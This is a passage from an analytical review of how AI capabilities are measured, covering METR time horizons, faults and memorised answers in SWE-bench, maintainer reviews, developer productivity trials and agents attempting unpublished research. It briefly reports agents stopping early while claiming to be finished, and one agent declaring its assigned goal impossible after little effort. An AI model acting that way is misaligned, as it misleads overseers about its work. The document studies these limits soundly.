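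Some models have a flatter curve. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. This gives a slope of about 0.4. The article infers that the model's advantage over older ones is mainly on longer tasks.

The 80% figure is less informative than it looks, though. In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors explains that the curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately. If a model improves at very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, and the model's estimated 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at anything.

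This method can't measure time horizons at much higher reliability, so they provide very little information about work where one failure in fifty is too many. With a slope of 0.6, the formula puts the 99% horizon about 200 times below the 50% one, but that is pure extrapolation. The note estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes made 2% of tasks impossible, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

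A model's 50% horizon describes its average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length must therefore differ a lot in some other property that affects whether models succeed.

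Task length predicts success well across the whole range, from one second to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. Time horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240).

METR trusts this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If its two-hour tasks were unusually easy, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate could still be about right.

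### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks differ from real work. They listed 16 complications, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. They then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score equal to the number of complications it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

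Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved over time at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is the best evidence in the original paper for a constant gap between tidy and messy work. But even the messiest task has only half of the complications on the list, so the comparison shows only that slightly messy tasks follow the same trend as tidy ones. To apply the result to a research paper, we have to assume that the trend also holds at scores of 9 to 15, where METR had no data. Harder work may just add more of the same difficulties, but some complications might also interact. For example, an irrelevant result is much harder to recognise when nobody has said what the project is for.

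The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs, 31 by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets are not directly comparable because o1 failed on harder tasks. They noticed that agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or needed to seek out information. Both conditions are common in research, and benchmarks with precise instructions and automatic scoring tend to leave them out.

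### Whose hours

How long a task takes depends on who does it. A newcomer to a large program may spend most of a day finding the right file, while the person who wrote the program would open that file at once.

METR timed contractors and the engineers who maintained its code on a small number of issues from its internal repository, which models could not have seen in training. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

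An eight-hour horizon in contractor time would therefore correspond to between 27 and 96 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. People forecasting the automation of AI research are usually more interested in experienced staff, who know their company's code and which experiments have already failed.

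If the ratio stayed constant, it would only shift the forecast. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds about 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling. But the ratio may well vary with the task. Getting to know the code could take nearly all of a contractor's time on a small fix but a much smaller share on a long project.

Another of METR's checks suggests that the choice of human times could also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from real programs. Horizons on these tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues used estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. They suspect that these estimates fall especially far below contractors' times on the easier tasks. If so, the estimates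 exaggerate the ratio between the times for hard and easy tasks, and the same improvement in models appears as more doublings.

### Other kinds of work

Time horizons also vary between fields. The January note summarises a follow-up study in which METR applied the method to other fields. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

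A model with a software horizon of ten hours would then have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes when it has to use a screen. A forecast based on the software figure would be badly wrong for work that also requires using a screen. METR did find similar exponential growth in the other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

The method may not work at all on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid for them. A job's price should roughly reflect how many hours an engineer needs, so models should fail more often on expensive jobs. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and success. According to the METR note, the reason is still unclear. Prices may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency. It is also possible that human time tracks difficulty on METR's tasks partly because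 of how METR designed them.

METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within one or two years. The note accepts that this could introduce selection bias, even though METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models. It also accepts a version of Adam Scholl's argument that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies train on, which the note describes as hard.

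### Are the human times good enough?

In a 2026 critique of METR's chart, Nathan Witkin objects mainly to the human times. He thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative to be the basis for a scale of AI ability.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are based on few successful attempts. In the original study, people attempted the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks 558 times and succeeded 286 times, or three or four times for each task that METR timed. METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone works on a task for six hours and fails, this suggests that the task takes longer than six hours, so excluding the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect, and METR thinks its times are probably too long compared with those of professionals doing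 equivalent work in their own jobs.

These problems make any single horizon estimate doubtful. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's note says its author has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The note adds that different reasonable conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter.

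The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in task length, because the tasks' lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Suppose METR has the shortest tasks right but has overestimated the length of the longest by a factor of two, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range is then 12 doublings instead of 13, so the real doubling time is only about 8% longer than METR's estimate. Errors of the kind Witkin describes would have to be much larger than this to overturn the long-run trend.

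This problem is more serious for claims that progress has recently accelerated, because those claims depend on a few models and the longest tasks. The note credits this point to Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, who observed that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much the trend sped up in 2025.

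The note still defends what it considers the most important conclusions, that horizons doubled every six or seven months over the long run and that a straight extrapolation reached one month of work in 2030. It is much more doubtful about what such a horizon would mean. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require collaboration. In its view, the tasks cannot be used to determine whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or do the whole job alone, because none of them involves back-and-forth with a person.

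He also warns against treating a doubled horizon as doubled automation. A model with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate how much faster research would go, METR would need to know how long people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves.

### Where longer tasks are barely harder

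METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They replace the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can bend but never go down. In the fuller of their two statistical models, each task has its own difficulty, which they estimate from the results of all the systems. The curve gives the typical difficulty of tasks of a given length. They also account for how related tasks, such as several versions of the same puzzle, tend to be easy or hard together.

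The time a task takes humans was a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, but a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a typical 2-minute one. Outside this range, the relationship was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On data kept out of the fitting, Nguyen and Fithian's approach predicted successes and failures better than a straight-line fit did.

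A possible explanation is that people spend some of their time on things that are easy for models. METR says that agents are faster than people partly because they need to look up fewer things and can often write a program in one go. If a task takes a person 20 minutes mainly because they have to read the manual for an unfamiliar package, it may be no harder than a 3-minute task for a model that doesn't need the manual.

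*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. Most of that tenfold rise falls within the flat stretch, so the chart exaggerates how much ability improved between the two models. But the flat stretch cannot explain later progress, such as the rise from 40 minutes to 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, because the line is nearly straight again at those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

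Their result also weakens the idea that each doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of a fixed size. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of a horizon, may be a large improvement in one part of the scale and a tiny one in another.

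The main worry for forecasts is the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks in the data. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, horizons could shoot up with little real improvement. If the curve gets steeper, they could stall while models keep improving at the same pace. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that neither will happen.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. In January, it had released a larger set, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and used it to recalculate the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the larger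 set consists of 157 HCAST tasks, 5 from RE-Bench and the 66 short software actions. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed these 228 tasks and note that METR used an expert's time estimate for 29% of them because it had no valid human times.

The larger set also soon had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was about two months older. But as Lee points out, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. This made it impossible to tell whether progress had sped up. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

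METR published its next update on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, by METR's estimate, and that others are more open-ended.

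The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If these figures are right, the trend is well ahead of the original forecast. A working week is about 40 hours, so two more doublings would bring the horizon to roughly a month of work. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

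A constant error in the estimated lengths would not change the date much. If every long task took half as long as METR thinks, the date would move by only 3.6 months. Cunningham's concern about the longest tasks is more serious. People often misjudge how long a project will take, and if METR's estimates become more exaggerated as tasks get longer, some of the apparent speed of progress comes from the estimates.

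The faster growth may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted both fields, and Epoch warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks inside companies.

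### Tasks that need judgement

In the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that were not scored automatically. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments. Faisal also reports that no model met the standard on work that needs judgement. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him, but thought much more work was needed.

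Designing an evaluation represents open-ended research much better than speeding up a program does. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, think of ways a model could cheat, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind. No program could check this, so METR relied on its own staff's opinion. Human grading makes the test slow and somewhat subjective, but it also makes training models on the same task expensive for developers, so success would be less likely to reflect heavy practice on similar problems.

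The result shows that models which can do a week of checkable work may still be unable to do a research task that METR's staff do as part of their jobs. The size of the gap is harder to judge, because usefulness to METR is a demanding standard. A competent design may be of no use to an organisation that already has something similar. It would help to know how many designs by experienced people the same judges would pass without knowing who wrote them.

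The philosophical-argument task could also reveal more about the rate of progress than the design task. Its scores can rise gradually, so testing successive models could show whether they are catching up with people and how quickly. If every design fails, a model that was nearly good enough gets the same result as one that was far from it, and METR cannot see improvement until some designs pass. Until METR has several rounds of results, these tasks provide evidence of a gap between models and people, but they cannot show whether models will take a few months or many years to close it.

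## SWE-bench: code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR had to ask its own staff to judge the evaluations that models designed. In open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, maintainers already make such judgements when they decide which changes to accept. Researchers can therefore ask a program's maintainers whether they would accept code that a model wrote for a benchmark.

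SWE-bench is a benchmark of software repairs. OpenAI and other developers reported scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, with nearly every major model release.

### How a past bug becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python programs. Each task begins with an issue, a report that describes a bug or requests a feature. Developers have already resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed set of changes) and written tests to go with it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from just before those changes, but not the tests, and has to write its own fix, called a patch.

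One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks that usernames contain only permitted characters, but the check also accepted names that ended with a line break. It compared each name with a pattern ending in $, which in Python matches either at the very end of a text or just before a final line break. The developers replaced $ with \Z, which matches only at the very end. Their fix changed two lines because Django has one check for plain English letters and another for all alphabets.

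A program then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. For the username bug, such a test could submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django refuses it. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the developers' fix and catch patches that break something else, for example by refusing ordinary names. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

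In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%.

### Unfair tests and remembered answers

That month, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 59.4% of the audited tasks, faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible.

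The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions. A model can fix the problem and still fail because it chose a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one task from the mathematics package SymPy describes only one of the three issues fixed in a single pull request, but its tests cover all three.

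These faults make scores too low. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would mean that models had almost nothing left to learn from this kind of task.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting named "edit_only", which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, so its training data evidently included information about later versions of Django.

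To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, adapting its questions over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out both changed lines for the username task, with their line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

Memorized answers make scores too high, but OpenAI does not estimate by how much. A model that can recite a fix when prompted may not have needed it to solve the task. For forecasting, memorized answers are probably a worse problem than unfair tests. A fixed set of unfair tests mostly limits how high scores can go, so progress seems to stall near the top. Newer models may have been trained on more of the answers than older ones, in which case part of the upward trend comes from memorization.

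OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

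If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model fails only 19.7%, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Models may also guess unstated requirements correctly or remember them, although OpenAI's earlier check found far less evidence of memorised answers in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. Dropping every broken task would therefore not show whether the published score was too high or too low.

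Better tests, written privately for new tasks, would largely solve both problems. They would still only check whether the code works, but maintainers also want code they can read, document and maintain for years.

### What maintainers turn down

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR hired four maintainers of three programs in SWE-bench Verified: the machine-learning package scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and decided whether they would merge each one into the program. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

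The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

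The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue. Better tests could in principle catch the last two problems. Testing whether code is needlessly long or fits the rest of the program is much harder, and Scholl expects benchmarks to leave out requirements of this kind.

The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models, which test scores alone would not have revealed.

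METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Clearer instructions about a project's standards might prevent many of the rejections. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require tests.

METR also counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. That is surprisingly few given how many unfair tests OpenAI found. The sample was small and not random, though, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults. If unfair tests are more common than METR's check suggests, the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

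METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) covered larger changes. The human fixes in it averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge.

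All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar rules, and one lacked some of the required functionality. Four patches are too few to establish how often passing patches have these problems, but they do show what the tests leave out. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The developers' 26 tests can check that a family emoji stays whole, but not whether the documentation would help anyone use the function.

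### A large gap and an uncertain trend

In an appendix to the maintainer study, METR converted its results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers accepting the code. The difference is 2.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the maintainer-based horizon would reach any given length less than a year after the test-based one. METR describes no correction in the appendix for the human patches that maintainers also rejected, so part of the difference may come from the maintainers' strictness.

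The rate of improvement is much less certain. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. Five models and one benchmark are too few to establish whether the gap is growing.

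### Developers working with AI

Maintainers in these studies judged patches as the models left them. A developer who works with a model can correct its mistakes, so code that isn't ready to merge may still be useful. This depends on whether the model saves more time than the developer spends instructing it and repairing its work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

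The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in machine learning and economics had predicted savings of 38% and 39%, respectively. At the time, leading models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

Several features of the trial help explain the difference. The projects were large and old, with over a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew things about them that they had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was also greater on issues they knew well. METR had similarly found that agents did much worse relative to its own maintainers than relative to contractors new to the code.

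Rejected patches explain only part of this. METR's *Research Update*, which drew its issues from the same trial, estimated that the agent's patches would take 42 minutes each to finish. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. At that rate, starting from the agent's draft should have saved nearly half the time. Either those rough estimates were too low, or developers lost the savings while writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and working out what it had done.

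The tools used in the trial are now well over a year old. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, working on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the original developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

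METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, which are the tasks where AI helps most. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

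*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. But no reanalysis can recover the true figure, because nobody timed the tasks that developers withheld. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. As AI becomes more useful, it will be harder to find developers willing to work without it, and a benchmark's predictive validity is difficult to establish without comparing work done with and without AI.

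### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study that did not rely on volunteers. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the year before, and compared how their activity changed.

Their main measure of coding activity is the number of commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete tools raised it by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%. The effect of the tools shrinks at almost every stage in between:

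| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the contrast, because only the 180% includes agents that work alone. Those agents cannot publish releases, and the researchers report no release effect for them. Without these agents, the comparison is between 140% and 30%.

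Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to publish, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. The pattern is similar in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise.

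This is weaker evidence about SWE-bench than the maintainers' reviews, because nobody examined the AI's code. Even if every AI patch were flawless, a team would still need time to review them and might put more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. Apps can also fail to find users for reasons unrelated to their code. Some of the bottlenecks may reflect what AI can't do. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that people have to step in on certain technical tasks because AI is not good at them. Release counts don't show whether a bottleneck comes from these limits, slow approvals or a lack of demand.

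The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they were getting busier. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. They made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for those who adopted agents that work alongside the developer, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the increase in coding. The study is more informative about how much a whole project speeds up when writing code gets faster, which forecasters also need to know to predict the pace of AI research.

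## Open-ended AI research: agents given unpublished research questions

Writing code is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when a promising result isn't credible. Benchmarks of AI research mostly leave these steps out, because their designers do them before the test begins.

### Optimising a score and replicating a paper

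On most of the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, which METR also used for its time horizons, the agent can run a scoring function to see exactly how good its current attempt is. It can then keep any change that raises the score, and it never has to decide whether the score is worth improving.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a broader task. The agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and has to write code that reproduces its experimental results, without using the original code. PaperBench then runs the agent's code on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

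Because no simple formula can score a whole replication, the researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the replication into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. A language model marks each requirement as pass or fail. Some requirements concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran or whether the results match the paper's. The final score is a weighted average, so if a paper makes two contributions and the first counts twice as much as the second, an agent that earns 60% on the first and 30% on the second scores (2 × 60 + 30) / 3 = 50%.

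In April 2025 the best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It started faster than the people but hardly improved after the first hour.

The harness strongly affected scores. Most models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or could not go on. A harness that removed the option of stopping and told agents to work in small steps raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%.

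Those models are now several generations old. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have become far better in the past two years at reproducing published research. It also cites cases in which agents beat human experts at research tasks scored on a fixed metric, such as making a small language model train faster.

But even a perfect PaperBench score would leave much of research untested, because the paper being replicated gives the agent the question, the method and the results. If the agent's numbers differ from the published ones, it knows that something is wrong. The original researchers had no published numbers to check against, so they had to work out whether a surprising result was a discovery or a bug.

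### Six days on an unanswered question

In what Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, an agent tries to answer the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. Because the findings are unpublished, the agent can't look them up or remember them from training.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. One, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personalities of language models. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could adjust one personality trait at a time, and whether this affected behaviour that the agent had not trained directly.

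The other paper, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can become less accurate without anyone noticing, for example when a hospital starts treating a different mix of patients. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes in harmless ways. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new patients and make use of something particular to this type of model.

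The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question through OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The model had a computer, web access, $3,000 of credit for running Claude and a separate budget for graphics processors. It could delegate work to copies of itself, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. It could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

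The agents originally had five days. Both handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rated a "weak reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another day. The researchers also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice about either research question.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This surprised the study's collaborators. Of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand, 9 had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The human researchers who had worked on the same questions were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early ones.

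The agents then gave up on those ideas too quickly. The one studying personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It still had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been asked for could not exist.

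### Why the authors rejected both papers

On a six-point scale like the one NeurIPS uses, the personality paper received a 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject").

Nguyen's main objection was that a few failed attempts do not show that every attempt must fail, an error he called "proof by example". The TabPFN paper also recommended a simpler alarm that did not use the model's internal workings, but he found that the alarm largely repeated two existing methods. Its accuracy score was 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

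In the personality paper, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model could pick up those words without becoming more formal in any other way. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". He also objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and that the results did not hold up when it expanded from five traits to ten.

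The agent's own reviewer had raised the same problem, asking how a fixed list of words could distinguish a wordy answer from one on a different topic. Over fifteen rounds of revision, these internal reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

The agents also managed their resources badly. Neither spent half of its $3,000, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers more appealing. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

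The internal reviews might matter more for forecasts than the papers do. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can train models on open-ended research at scale by rewarding work that the reviewers like. That would undercut Scholl's argument that models get much less practice on problems without an automatic check. But both of these papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To find out whether the reviewers can tell the difference, someone would need to give them a mixture of good and bad papers.

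### Trying a second model

Many of the study's collaborators thought a better harness might change the outcome, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own harness. They gave it the same time and money.

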